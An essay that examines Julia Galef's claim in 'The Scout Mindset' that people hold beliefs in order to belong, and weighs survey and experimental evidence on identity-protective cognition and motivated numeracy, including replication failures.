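# Beliefs held in order to belong: Julia Galef's account in "The Scout Mindset" and the evidence for it

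## What Galef says about belonging

*The Scout Mindset* is a popular book on reasoning by Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host who in 2012 co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on decision-making. Penguin Random House (2021) published it on 13 April 2021. The book is about motivated reasoning, which is reasoning that people steer, usually unconsciously, toward what they want to be true. In an early chapter, Galef lists what people get out of this habit, ending with belonging. People defend some beliefs, true or not, because those beliefs keep them in good standing with a group.

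Galef calls motivated reasoning "soldier mindset". In a Mindscape podcast interview, *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, she explained that the metaphor comes from the way people talk about argument. They shoot down a claim, poke holes in it, or concede a point as an army cedes ground. She contrasts the soldier with the scout, who may hope to find a bridge across the river but whose job is to draw an accurate map. Goodreads' *The Scout Mindset Quotes* gives her definition of scout mindset as a motivation "to see things as they are, not as you wish they were". She borrows a way of telling the two mindsets apart from the psychologist Tom Gilovich. When people like a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and look for an excuse to accept it. When they dislike it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a way out. These standards are very different because almost any claim has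 something in its favour and almost any study has a flaw. A scout asks "Is it true?" whether or not they like the claim.

In chapter 2, Galef names six things that soldier mindset does for people. Three are emotional (comfort, self-esteem, and morale for hard tasks) and three are social (persuading others, looking good to them, and belonging to one's groups). She lists them before proposing any reform because of Chesterton's fence, a principle from a 1929 essay by G. K. Chesterton. It holds that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why somebody put it there before pulling it down. Galef also had a practical reason. She told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), that she had once expected lessons in logic and cognitive bias to improve people's reasoning, but then noticed people on internet forums applying those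 lessons to everybody's arguments but their own. If soldier mindset protects something people care about, more instruction won't remove their motive for it.

### The belonging passage

Galef starts with an extreme case, strict religious communities, where people who lose their faith can also lose family and friends. Most groups are milder, but she thinks all of them have beliefs that they tacitly expect members to share. Her examples, which Goodreads reproduces, include "Climate change is a serious problem" and "Children are a blessing". Evidence bears directly on the first but hardly at all on the second, so her account of belonging covers values as well as facts. The usual penalty for dissent is some distance from other members, not expulsion.

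Galef says a group expects its members to agree with its beliefs and also to show loyalty by "rejecting any evidence that threatens its figurative honor". She cites studies in which committed gamers and Catholics were the most sceptical of charges against their own side. The idea is close to what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls identity-protective cognition.

Galef allows that deference, adopting a view because the people who hold it are probably right, is often sensible. She borrows a joke from the web comic *xkcd* about the question parents ask, whether you would jump off a bridge if all your friends did. If they all jumped, it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went mad at once. Agreeing with a consensus becomes motivated reasoning when the believer would not even *want* to find out that it was wrong.

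Galef illustrates this with a woman named Katja, who grew up in a "hippie" town where environmentalism was the common creed. When Katja came across good economic arguments in favour of logging companies, she felt sick. She took the arguments as a threat even though she had found nothing wrong with them, whereas someone who had merely trusted her neighbours about forestry would have taken them as new information. Katja's reaction fits the criterion well, but it is one person's recollection of a feeling that could have had other sources. A girl who loved forests might feel sick at an argument for cutting them down even if her neighbours would never learn what she thought of it.

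Galef offered a related check in the Mindscape interview, when the host, the physicist Sean Carroll, wondered how to tell which crackpot theories deserve a hearing. She replied that nobody has to look into all of them. It is honest to dismiss a claim because it looks very unlikely given everything else one knows, but dismissing it because one doesn't want it to be true is soldier mindset. One sign of soldier mindset is anger when *other* people look into the question, since their inquiry takes none of the angry person's time. Like Katja's sickness, this anger is useful because a person can notice it before settling who is right.

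Galef ends the passage with cultures that punish high self-regard, a pattern known as tall poppy syndrome. People who want to fit in there may learn to think little of their own talents and ambitions. Belonging can therefore work against self-esteem, which is another function on her list. "Wishful thinking" is also a poor label for the whole phenomenon, because nobody would wish for such an unflattering belief for its own sake.

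Belonging is closely related to the fifth function, image, which covers beliefs that make their holder look good. *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, a review of the book by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes the question Galef thinks people implicitly ask themselves here: "What kind of person would believe a claim like this". She credits another economist, Robin Hanson, with comparing beliefs to clothes. Someone who adopts a bleak philosophy because it seems edgy is serving image, and may be trying to impress strangers. Someone in Katja's town who keeps the local view of logging to avoid becoming an outsider is serving belonging, so only the town's opinion matters. The two functions can conflict, since a contrarian view that makes someone interesting at a party may also estrange him from his family.

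In practice, the desire to look good and the desire to belong often occur together. In one *Book Review*, a software blogger admits that he joked about Donald Trump instead of knowing much about the subject, and says the habit helped him both look clever and feel that he belonged. In another *Book Review*, from the discussion forum The Motte, the writer accepts that people sometimes profess views for show, but can't see how an observer would tell them from sincere believers. Galef's claim is even harder to check from outside, because in her account social pressure shapes the belief itself, so the believer is sincere and has no different private opinion to discover.

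### Judgment against belonging

Chapter 3 treats all this as a trade-off. Scout mindset gives people better judgment, soldier mindset gives them emotional and social benefits, and they often have to give up some of one to get more of the other. The Motte's reviewer describes how people make this trade-off for belonging, by fighting off doubts about a community's core beliefs to avoid upsetting the group. Because self-deception happens outside conscious awareness, people make these trade-offs unconsciously, case by case.

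Whether people put accuracy or belonging first depends on the stakes. Greenberg gave the example of a person looking for the address of an appointment, who will take reliable directions even from a member of an enemy tribe. Galef's counterexample was politics, where agreeing with one's own side brings acceptance, while being right about a policy brings a single citizen no direct benefit.

On that description, soldier mindset about politics looks worthwhile, and some economists think it is. Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". Epistemic rationality means holding well-justified beliefs, and instrumental rationality means acting effectively to get what one wants. A rationally irrational person gives up just enough of the first to serve the second. Such a person would, in the book's words, "deny problems only when the comfort of denial is sufficiently high" and the chance of fixing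 them sufficiently low. To belong, they would go along with the group's mistakes about distant matters but see clearly about their own medical treatment. Galef told Greenberg that this is one of the best objections to her thesis. If people really were this good at choosing when to be irrational, she said, she would have little to offer them.

Galef thinks people are bad at weighing the benefits of defending a belief against those of admitting an error, and that they consistently lean towards defending it. The *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, lists her reasons. One is present bias, the tendency to overweight immediate rewards. Defending a belief feels good now, while the benefits of admitting an error come later. People also undervalue habits. Conceding a point about immigration may gain a person nothing, but it is practice for conceding a point about a failing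 business or a bad relationship. They also overlook the ripple effects of self-deception. Her example is a man who flatters himself about his looks, has to explain why women turn him down, decides that women are shallow, and then has to explain why everyone tells him they aren't. Finally, people overestimate social costs, which in her words "feel a lot more significant than they actually are".

Galef's points about habits and ripple effects apply easily to belonging. Present bias is less convincing here. It explains why someone nods along at dinner, but a place in a family or a church brings benefits for decades, and a person who protects it could be thinking very far ahead. Galef's remark about social consequences has a similar limit, because the ones she mentions are looking weird and making a fool of oneself. People probably do exaggerate those embarrassments, but a believer whose parents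 will stop speaking to her may be estimating what she would lose quite accurately.

Galef's most important argument about belonging may be that human instincts "evolved in a different world, one better suited to the soldier". Exile from the band could once have meant death. People's happiness now depends much less on accommodating the "social groups you happened to be born into", because they can join others. Galef is wary of evolutionary stories in general, though, and told Greenberg that her thesis rests only on the observable fact that it feels good to conclude that one's own tribe is right.

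In *Chapter 15*, part of a read-along on the forum LessWrong, Galef wrote that she had spent months on the research literature about motivated reasoning and "thought it was mostly pretty bad". She kept a handful of studies that she trusted more than most and based her case for scout mindset on arguments that readers can check for themselves. She claims only that most people would benefit from seeking somewhat more truth than they do by default, not that everyone is always better off with the truth. Her reasons support that claim if one accepts that the biases all lean the same way. They don't show how much more truth people should seek, or whether holding a particular belief to belong to a particular group does more harm than good.

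### What she would have people do

Galef proposes the conformity test, one of five thought experiments in chapter 5, to detect the problem: "If other people no longer held this view, would you still hold it?" She learned the idea when she was young, on a family camping trip. An older cousin played her a song and said it was her own favourite. Galef said it was her favourite too, and the cousin then revealed that she actually liked it least. Kling describes an office version, in which an employee who is about to agree with the boss about a project first imagines that the boss had opposed it. Galef insists that people picture the changed situation in some detail, because if they merely put the question into words, they can give themselves the answer they prefer.

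The test has a weakness that follows from Galef's own account of deference. Someone who believes a claim in chemistry only because chemists do ought to change their mind if the chemists do, and would therefore fail the test while reasoning well. Failing shows that a belief depends on other people, but not whether it rests on trust in their knowledge or a wish to belong. The question raised by Katja's story, whether one would *want* to know, does distinguish these, so the two checks work better together. Galef herself writes that her thought experiments "aren't oracles".

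Recognizing that one holds a belief in order to belong does not remove the need to belong. Galef suggests that a person who has to suppress disagreement to belong could look for a community that fits better. In the last chapter she goes further, advising readers who want to change their thinking "to change the people you surround yourself with". They can seek out friends, role models and online circles that respect a person for saying "I was wrong". This remedy leaves the wish to belong intact and tries to direct it toward a better group. It also addresses present bias, because admitting an error in such a group earns immediate approval.

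Matuschak's reading notes on the book, also titled *The Scout Mindset*, match each of the six functions to its remedy. He notes that for comfort, Galef offers honest substitutes, such as making a plan or noticing a silver lining. For belonging, he finds mostly a warning against feeling it too strongly. He gives too little credit to her advice about choosing company, though that advice is of little help to people who want to stay in their group and keep their doubts about it.

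### Two costs of leaving the ranks

Kling likes the book but objects that self-scepticism may well serve an individual without serving the group. A society that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent, he writes, could outlast one where "anything goes", because it can demand sacrifice from its members. He suspects this conflict between personal and collective advantage is why soldier mindset is so hard to give up.

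Galef's argument in chapter 3 is about a person's own interest, not the group's, and Kling accepts that part. A better reply to Kling is that a group can demand loyalty to its purpose without demanding loyalty to its factual beliefs, and that confusing the two can hurt the group. Galef gives the example of the Humane League, an animal-welfare organisation that gave up protests in favour of negotiating with large companies. Its members remained as devoted to animals as before but dropped a belief about what works. A rule against questioning the protests would have badly hurt their cause. Kling's point still holds for groups united by a factual belief, such as a church whose members unite around a creed. Open inquiry could dissolve such a group, even if it benefited the members.

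The other objection comes from a reader of one of Galef's interviews, who points out that many people belong to communities full of capable, well-meaning colleagues on whom their life's projects depend. Some of these communities ostracise anyone who publicly questions certain empirical beliefs, and a member who is told to find new friends and co-workers would find that hard to do. Galef's easier suggestion, that readers curate their online company, met the same complaint. A commenter in the LessWrong read-along said it would take "monastic dedication", and another replied that people can and do become monks.

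Galef's best defence is that scout mindset, as she told Carroll, concerns only how a person decides what to believe, whereas groups ostracise people for what they say. Someone can privately conclude that the group is wrong about logging, say nothing for now, and still make better decisions for knowing it, including whether to stay. But keeping a secret from close friends is tiring. By her own account, sincere belief is what wins a group's trust, so the quiet doubter loses some of the ease of belonging even if nobody finds out. Better judgment may be worth that loss to a person with somewhere else to go, but the reader's objection still holds for a person without.

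## Surveys and field data on group loyalty and belief

Galef's account of belonging is a claim about what causes people's beliefs, and much of the survey evidence for such claims comes from Dan Kahan. He and his colleagues at the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies why Americans disagree about risks, define identity-protective cognition as a tendency to fit one's perceptions of risks and related facts to whatever strengthens one's connection to important groups. Those groups give their members emotional and material benefits, which members may lose if they accept evidence the group rejects.

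To test this, Kahan needed a way to tell which groups people care about. He took it from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people's fears reflect the kind of society they want to live in. His surveys place each person on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical to egalitarian and measures how much the person thinks authority and rewards should depend on social rank. The second runs from individualist to communitarian and measures how much the person thinks people should fend for themselves without help from the community. Kahan calls a position on the two scales a cultural worldview. A worldview is only a proxy for a group, because the scales measure what people value, not which groups they belong to or who their friends are.

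### Why it can pay to agree with one's friends

Kahan doesn't regard identity-protective cognition as stupidity. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, he makes an argument about climate change that is much like Galef's about politics. He argues that a person's mistake about climate change doesn't increase the risks she faces, but disagreeing with her friends can lead them to shun her. This is close to Caplan's rational irrationality, but Kahan puts more weight on how such reasoning affects everyone else.

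Suppose that a country has a million citizens, that good climate policy would be worth $1,000 to each of them, and that each citizen who gets the facts right brings the country a millionth of the way to that policy. A woman who gets the facts right then gains a tenth of a cent. If her friends hold the opposite view, and their coldness towards her for disagreeing would be as bad for her as losing $100, she does better to agree with them. Yet her accuracy would have been worth $1,000 to the country as a whole, ten times the loss she avoids. If all million citizens make the same choice, each avoids a $100 loss but misses a $1,000 gain.

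Kahan calls this a tragedy of the commons, after the herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding one more animal. The comparison is slightly off, since a herder gains from the extra animal whatever the others do, but the woman pays her $100 only while her friends hold the mistaken view. If they all changed their minds together, nobody would pay anything. Kahan's remedy fits her situation better than the herders'. He wants to stop positions on climate change from serving as badges of group membership, which would remove the $100 penalty.

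The argument depends on dissent really harming the dissenter, which opinion surveys can't establish. It also doesn't explain why the woman should *believe* what her friends believe when she could just say she does. Galef's view that groups trust sincere believers would explain this, but it is a further assumption.

### The white male effect

White men in the United States tend to worry less than women and minorities about dangers as different as pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. Researchers call this the white male effect. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,800 people to test whether worldviews could explain it.

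The usual explanations for why white men worry less about risk than women and black men are open to doubt. Lack of education can't account for the gap, which persists among people with the same schooling. Even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk, women worry more than men. The theory that women are more cautious because they look after others doesn't explain why black men worry about as much as women do. Feeling politically powerless makes people more fearful, but race and sex still predict fear after researchers allow for it.

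Kahan and his colleagues found that race and sex affected how people saw risks only in combination with certain worldviews. White men who were both hierarchical and individualist, less than a sixth of the population, were so dismissive of risks that they lowered the average level of concern among white men. Once the researchers accounted for this group, the difference between white men and everyone else disappeared. Among egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical communitarians, white men were no less concerned about risks than anyone else.

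According to the Cultural Cognition Project, these men gain status from the activities that critics call dangerous. In their circles a man earns respect by running a business, or by owning a gun and protecting his family with it. If industry and guns are dangerous, the government has a reason to restrict them, and the men most associated with them lose esteem. This explanation also predicts that hierarchical individualists will worry about the dangers of regulation and about private activities that offend their values. Kahan reports that a later survey found both patterns. This is good evidence against the idea that white men are simply bolder, or less attentive to danger of any kind.

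The survey shows that values predict which risks people take seriously. It is weaker evidence that people hold these beliefs in order to belong, which is the explanation Kahan's theory adds. An individualist already thinks that people should manage their own affairs, and may doubt claims that would justify regulation because he distrusts regulators. He could reason this way even if he had no group to fit in with.

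### Climate change and scientific knowledge

In chapter 4 of her book, Galef uses Kahan's work on climate change to argue that being clever and well informed doesn't make someone a scout. The Motte's *Book Review* reproduces her figures. Among Americans with the least "scientific intelligence", about 33 per cent of both liberals and conservatives believe that humans are causing global warming. Among those with the most, nearly 100 per cent of liberals and 20 per cent of conservatives believe it.

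Kahan's own numbers are similar to Galef's, though they don't match exactly. *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* describes his survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans in April and May 2014. He measured their grasp of science with 18 questions. Some tested simple facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Others tested reasoning, and one of the hardest asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive test for breast cancer has the disease. He counted people as believing in human-caused warming only if they said both that there is solid evidence of warming and that human activity is the main cause.

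At the average science score, a liberal Democrat had nearly an 80 per cent chance of giving that answer, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20 per cent chance. At one standard deviation higher, above about 84 per cent of the population, the figures were 90 and 13 per cent. Galef's 20 per cent for conservatives at the very top is therefore a little high by this survey, but the gap she describes is about the right size. All these figures come from curves that Kahan fitted to the answers. Such curves are least reliable at the extremes, where Galef took her figures, because few respondents have such scores.

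If there really is no gap between liberals and conservatives at the lowest scores, most of it has already opened by the average score, where it is about 60 points. The next standard deviation adds fewer than 20. Galef's lesson about clever people is correct, but the finding applies at least as much to ordinary people.

The agreement between low scorers with different politics may also come partly from guessing, rather than from open-mindedness. People who don't understand the questions, or don't read them, will give answers that have little to do with their politics. Someone choosing at random between "no warming", "natural causes" and "human activity" would pick "human activity" about a third of the time.

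Kahan uses the pattern to argue against a popular explanation of the climate dispute, that people get climate change wrong because they rely on gut feeling and don't think hard enough. If that were true, skilled reasoners should be more concerned about the climate and disagree less. An earlier study by the Cultural Cognition Project, published in *Nature Climate Change*, found that they disagreed most. Kahan argues that reasoning skill helps people find evidence for their group's view and explain away the rest. He writes that the trouble is "not too little rationality but in a sense too much". In Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, he says the same thing happens with nuclear power, gun control and fracking, and that people need curiosity about science as well as knowledge.

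Kahan's comparison of climate change with evolution raises the question of whether these surveys measure belief at all. When his survey asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals, a non-religious person with an average science score had an 80 per cent chance of answering "true", and a religious person with the same score about 30 per cent. In a version that began with the words "According to the theory of evolution", the difference between religious and non-religious people disappeared. Religious respondents knew what biologists think, but didn't endorse it when asked for their own view. Kahan concludes that the plain question measures people's identity rather than their knowledge. He also finds that Americans of different cultural outlooks disagree very little about what climate scientists have discovered when the questions don't ask them to take sides.

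This helps Kahan's theory but is awkward for Galef's, which is about sincere belief. Someone who knows what the scientists say and chooses the opposite answer could be sincerely rejecting their view or showing which side she is on, and we can't tell which from the survey.

### Gamers and Catholics

Galef illustrates group loyalty with two smaller groups, and her descriptions closely fit two pieces of research. The one on gamers, *Gamers against science* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2014), reports three studies that measured how strongly regular video game players identified with other gamers and how they judged research linking violent games to harm. Those who identified more strongly judged the research more harshly. They felt that it stigmatised gamers, and in one study their anger about it also helped to explain their judgments. They dismissed the whole field as well as the study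 they had read about.

Nauroth and colleagues tested whether keen gamers reject research that contradicts them because they play more or already believe that games are harmless. They found that neither gaming habits nor opinions about games could explain the effect of identification. This study is more informative than most surveys on the subject because it separates attachment to a group from at least one of the beliefs that usually go with it.

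*Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* (Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up, tested whether gamers also attack such research in public. For the first of its three studies, the researchers took 84 people who played at least two hours a week from a larger German survey. They used ten statements, such as "I am glad to be a gamer", to measure how strongly people identified as gamers, and asked whether they had posted comments about the research. Strong identifiers were more likely to post against it if they thought it pointed to harm. The effect was modest. In one version of the analysis, the combination of identification and threat explained an extra 5 per cent of the variation in posting. In the second study, strong identifiers applied the "Must I believe this?" standard to threatening research by criticising its methods. Identification made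 no difference to how people treated the methods of non-threatening research.

The third study provides the most direct evidence about motive. Some gamers were first invited to affirm the good qualities of gamers as a group, and others to affirm their own personal values. Identification with gamers stopped predicting hostile comments only among those who had affirmed the group. So the hostile gamers seem to have been protecting the reputation of gamers, not their personal pride. That isn't quite the same as protecting their place in the group, since a gamer might resent the slur even if no other gamer would ever know what he thought.

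Another difficulty with treating the gamers as biased is that they may have been right. The largest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) concluded in 2010 that violent games cause aggression, but *Opinions on Video Game Influences on Public Health* lists others that found no such effect. In a published discussion between Sørensen, Elson and Rothmund (a co-author of the gamer studies), one speaker says a later reanalysis is reason to be increasingly sceptical of the 2010 conclusion. Loyalty may have led gamers to look for flaws that really existed. Nauroth and colleagues show that strong and weak identifiers apply different standards, but they don't show that the strong identifiers reached the wrong answer.

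For Catholics, the likely source is Minto, Hornsey and colleagues (2016), *A Social Identity Approach to Understanding Responses to Child Sexual Abuse Allegations*. They began with two opposite predictions, that people would judge an accused member of their own group more harshly than an outsider, or more leniently. Groups are often especially hard on members who disgrace them, but earlier work suggested that this holds only when guilt is certain. In one earlier experiment, Dutch people judged an illegal ticket seller more harshly if he was Dutch rather than German when they knew he was guilty, but more leniently when his guilt was in doubt.

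Minto and colleagues gave 601 Americans a summary of a real case in which a 26-year-old man accused a priest of abusing him when he was ten. The summary included the priest's defence. Participants rated how credible each man was, and how far they agreed with sceptical statements such as "Accusations like this are often made up or exaggerated". In a second study, 404 Americans read the same accusation with one of two sets of evidence. Half read that the priest had faced earlier charges and that the Church would not help to defend him. The other half read that there was no other known victim and that a jury had found too little evidence to convict. The table gives the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

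| Group | Scepticism, first study | Scepticism, second study | Belief in the priest's guilt, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 3.60 | 3.17 | 5.14 |
| Other Christians | 3.19 | 2.73 | 5.36 |
| Non-Christians | 2.67 | 2.20 | 5.57 |

Catholics were the most sceptical, as Galef says, but on average even they leaned towards believing the accuser. Religious group explained about 5 per cent of the variation in scepticism in the first study and 8 per cent in the second, but only 2 per cent of the variation in belief in the priest's guilt. The difference between Catholics and other Christians came from Catholics who identified strongly with their religion. They were 0.8 points more sceptical than equally committed non-Catholic Christians in the first study and 1.1 points more in the second. Catholics and other Christians who identified weakly with their religion hardly differed.

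The stronger evidence raised the average belief in the priest's guilt from 5.03 to 5.71, and Minto and colleagues found no sign that Catholics responded to it less than other people did. They had expected strong evidence to shrink the gap between the groups, and were surprised that it didn't. They suggest that loyal Catholics need only a little doubt to defend a priest. But people who resist unwelcome evidence should respond less than others when it gets stronger. The results fit at least as well with a group that starts with a higher opinion of priests and then responds to the evidence as much as anyone else.

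Minto and colleagues only "presume" that the Catholics' motive was to protect their collective self-image. In Galef's terms, that is partly self-esteem, since people take pride in the groups they belong to. Neither the studies of Catholics nor those of gamers asked participants whether they expected other members to treat them worse for believing the accusation or the research.

### What dissent costs

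Better evidence on that point comes from people's behaviour towards each other. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, tracked 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods, without the users knowing. When members of a group shared fake news and another member did not, that member later had less interaction with the others.

This supports the premise Kahan's argument depends on, that groups can penalise someone just for not going along with a falsehood, even without open dissent. The penalty is the kind Galef expects in most groups. It is much milder than the "devastating consequences" Kahan thinks could follow from taking the wrong side on climate change, and it may bother people less coming from an online acquaintance than from a sister. Some pairs may also have drifted apart because their interests changed, rather than as a punishment.

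Twitter records show what people share, but people can share a story without believing it. PsyPost's *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized* reports that Lawson and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether social pressure makes people believe false stories or only share them. If people only share them, their judgment may be unaffected.

### Other reasons why members of a group agree

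People in the same group share a wish to stay in it, but they also read the same newspapers and trust the same experts. A conservative who follows the news closely will know more of the arguments against climate science than one who doesn't, and may sincerely find them convincing because they come from people who, as far as he can tell, have been right about other things. This could make liberals and conservatives diverge as their knowledge grows, even if none of them cared what their friends thought.

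Members also share experiences. A devout Catholic has probably known several priests, and if they were all kind, she has some reason to be surprised by an accusation against another. This may be poor reasoning, since abusers can also seem kind, but she would be misjudging evidence rather than trying to fit in. Such reasoning would explain why the most committed Catholics were the most sceptical, and why they still responded to the stronger case against the priest.

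People's beliefs can also affect which groups they belong to and how much they care about them. Catholics who found the accusations against priests credible may have left the Church, or stopped caring much about it, before Minto and colleagues ran their survey. The strongly committed Catholics who remained would then be sceptical of the accusations on average, even if nobody had changed a belief in order to belong. Likewise, a gamer who comes to think that games are harmful may stop being glad to be a gamer, and someone who worries about the climate may leave the Republican Party.

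The gamer studies address some of this by taking people's existing opinions and habits into account. The climate surveys and the white male study mostly don't. But several of these causes could operate at once, and a wish to belong may influence which newspaper a person reads. To isolate the effect of that wish, researchers would have to change what people think their group believes while giving everyone the same evidence, then see whether people's own beliefs change to match.

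## Experiments on whether the wish to belong changes belief

The best-known experiment on group loyalty and reasoning varies the evidence people see rather than what they think their group believes. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of gun control. If people interpret the same numbers differently when the topic is gun control, something besides arithmetic is affecting their answers.

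### The motivated numeracy experiment

In the skin-cream version, researchers had supposedly given a new cream to one group of patients with rashes but not to another, then counted how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), which later repeated the experiment, gives the numbers. The last column, which participants didn't see, shows the rates they needed to work out.

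| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Patients did better without the cream. About 84% of those who didn't use it got better (107 of 128), compared with about 75% of those who did (223 of 298). Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. One is to compare the users who got better with those who got worse (223 against 75), which doesn't account for the untreated patients, most of whom also got better. The other is to compare how many people got better with and without the cream (223 against 107), which doesn't account for the different sizes of the two groups.

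In the gun-control story, the rows showed cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime rose or fell. With the 223 under "increase in crime", bans seem to raise crime if one compares the raw counts, but the rates suggest the opposite. Crime rose in 74.8 per cent of the cities with a ban and 83.6 per cent of those without. Each story also had a version with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Each participant saw one of the four versions, chosen at random.

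The researchers also used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Overall, 59 per cent of participants misread the table. Among those who solved at least seven problems, roughly the top tenth, 75 per cent read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57 per cent read the gun table correctly.

Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin-cream table. But liberal Democrats read the gun-ban table better when it showed that bans reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that bans increased it. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, among people who solved three of the nine numeracy problems, those whose politics fit the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who solved seven, the gap was 45 points. This pattern is called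 motivated numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this result to when people stop thinking. A numerate conservative who sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban likes that answer and looks no further. A numerate liberal dislikes it, keeps looking, and discovers that the rates favour the ban. A less numerate liberal would also like to reject the first answer but can't work out what is wrong with it. Looking for a way to reject an unwelcome conclusion is close to the "Must I believe this?" standard that Galef describes. The explanation also fits the detailed results. When the right answer was welcome, high numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals. When it was unwelcome, the gains were only 3 and 11 points, which could have been due to chance.

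However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps is imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. If about a tenth of the sample solved seven or more problems and half of those saw a gun table, the result for highly numerate people is based on about 55 people and a statistical model fitted to everyone else.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The experiment supports the claim that people read evidence in their own side's favour, and the further claim that skilled reasoners do this more than other people. Later studies have treated these two claims very differently. The second made the experiment famous because it implies that better education in statistics could leave a country more divided.

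Ballarini and Sloman made an early challenge to the claim about skilled reasoners, reporting at a 2017 conference that they had failed to find the effect. A guest writer on the Cultural Cognition Project's website questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. In an exchange published on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. One of the study's co-authors agreed that the sample should have been larger and more conservative, but still came away with "less faith in the general rule".

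Persson and colleagues (2021) addressed the complaint about sample size in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. They set out their analysis in advance and recruited 3,000 people. According to Yu and Opfer, the replication showed no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

The most demanding test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan had argued that failed replications used small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population. One of the original researchers had first confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and added four other divisive topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

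People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half of participants even showed the larger effect. They did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half, although the difference between the halves could have been chance.

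These results undermine Kahan's stronger claim but mostly don't contradict Galef's lesson about clever people. Across the five topics, numerate people made fewer mistakes overall but favoured their own side about as much as other people did.

Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier success by an independent team, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. They class the study by Persson and colleagues as mixed, whereas Yu and Opfer call it a failure. Later work hasn't confirmed the effect. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that people judged two invented studies in line with their attitudes, and that numerate people were better at telling the studies' results apart. Its evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured their own view.

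The weaker claim, that people favour their own side, has held up in more tests, though not in all of them. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans read them equally well. This is surprising because the parties argued bitterly about some of these measures, and it suggests that a public dispute isn't enough to make people misread a table.

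### Loyalty or prior belief

Even a reliable political gap wouldn't show that people misread tables out of loyalty. Researchers can randomly assign the tables but not people's politics, and liberals and conservatives already hold different beliefs about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). People who reason well may rely more on what they already believe about a topic, which could produce Kahan's pattern even if they didn't care about their group.

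Relying on a prior belief can be reasonable. Suppose a woman glances at the table and gets the impression that crime rose under the ban, and suppose that such glances are right 60 per cent of the time. From what she has read before, she expects 80 out of 100 studies like this to find that bans reduce crime and the other 20 to find a rise. Her glance would correctly suggest a rise in 12 of the 20 and wrongly suggest one in 32 of the 80. So when a glance suggests a rise, it is right in only 12 cases out of 44, or 27 per cent, and she should check the sum before trusting it. A man with the opposite expectation could be 86 per cent confident in the same glance and would have less reason to check. The two would read the table differently even if neither wished to belong to a group.

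An unexpected result in the original experiment is easier to explain by expectations than by party loyalty. Kahan and colleagues found that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that bans increased crime than when it showed that they reduced it. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to be ineffective.

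Yu and Opfer found something similar with 1,000 American adults. Numeracy didn't significantly increase the gap between political camps, but it did increase the effect of people's stated prior beliefs about whether gun control raises crime. It also increased the effect of their prior beliefs about the skin cream, on which no party has a position. This supports the objection, but not conclusively. Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, people's answers to the main task were about as accurate as guessing, and it is odd that so many had opinions about a cream they had never heard of.

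The difficulty of the table may also matter. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked British participants about invented data on whether Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants' answers favoured their ideology at first. Explaining how to do the sum barely reduced this bias, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. This would happen if people relied on their expectations when a sum was hard. It might also happen if they wanted to protect their side but couldn't find a respectable way to deny a plain percentage.

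Philosophers have questioned whether the original effect, if real, would count as motivated reasoning. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue that on Kahan's account people are motivated to *reason*, but don't engage in motivated reasoning. A numerate liberal who distrusts her first impression does the sum and gets it right. Her politics affects whether she does the sum, but her arithmetic is sound. I would still call it a bias to stop early whenever the answer is pleasant, because it leaves a person with more errors in one direction than the other.

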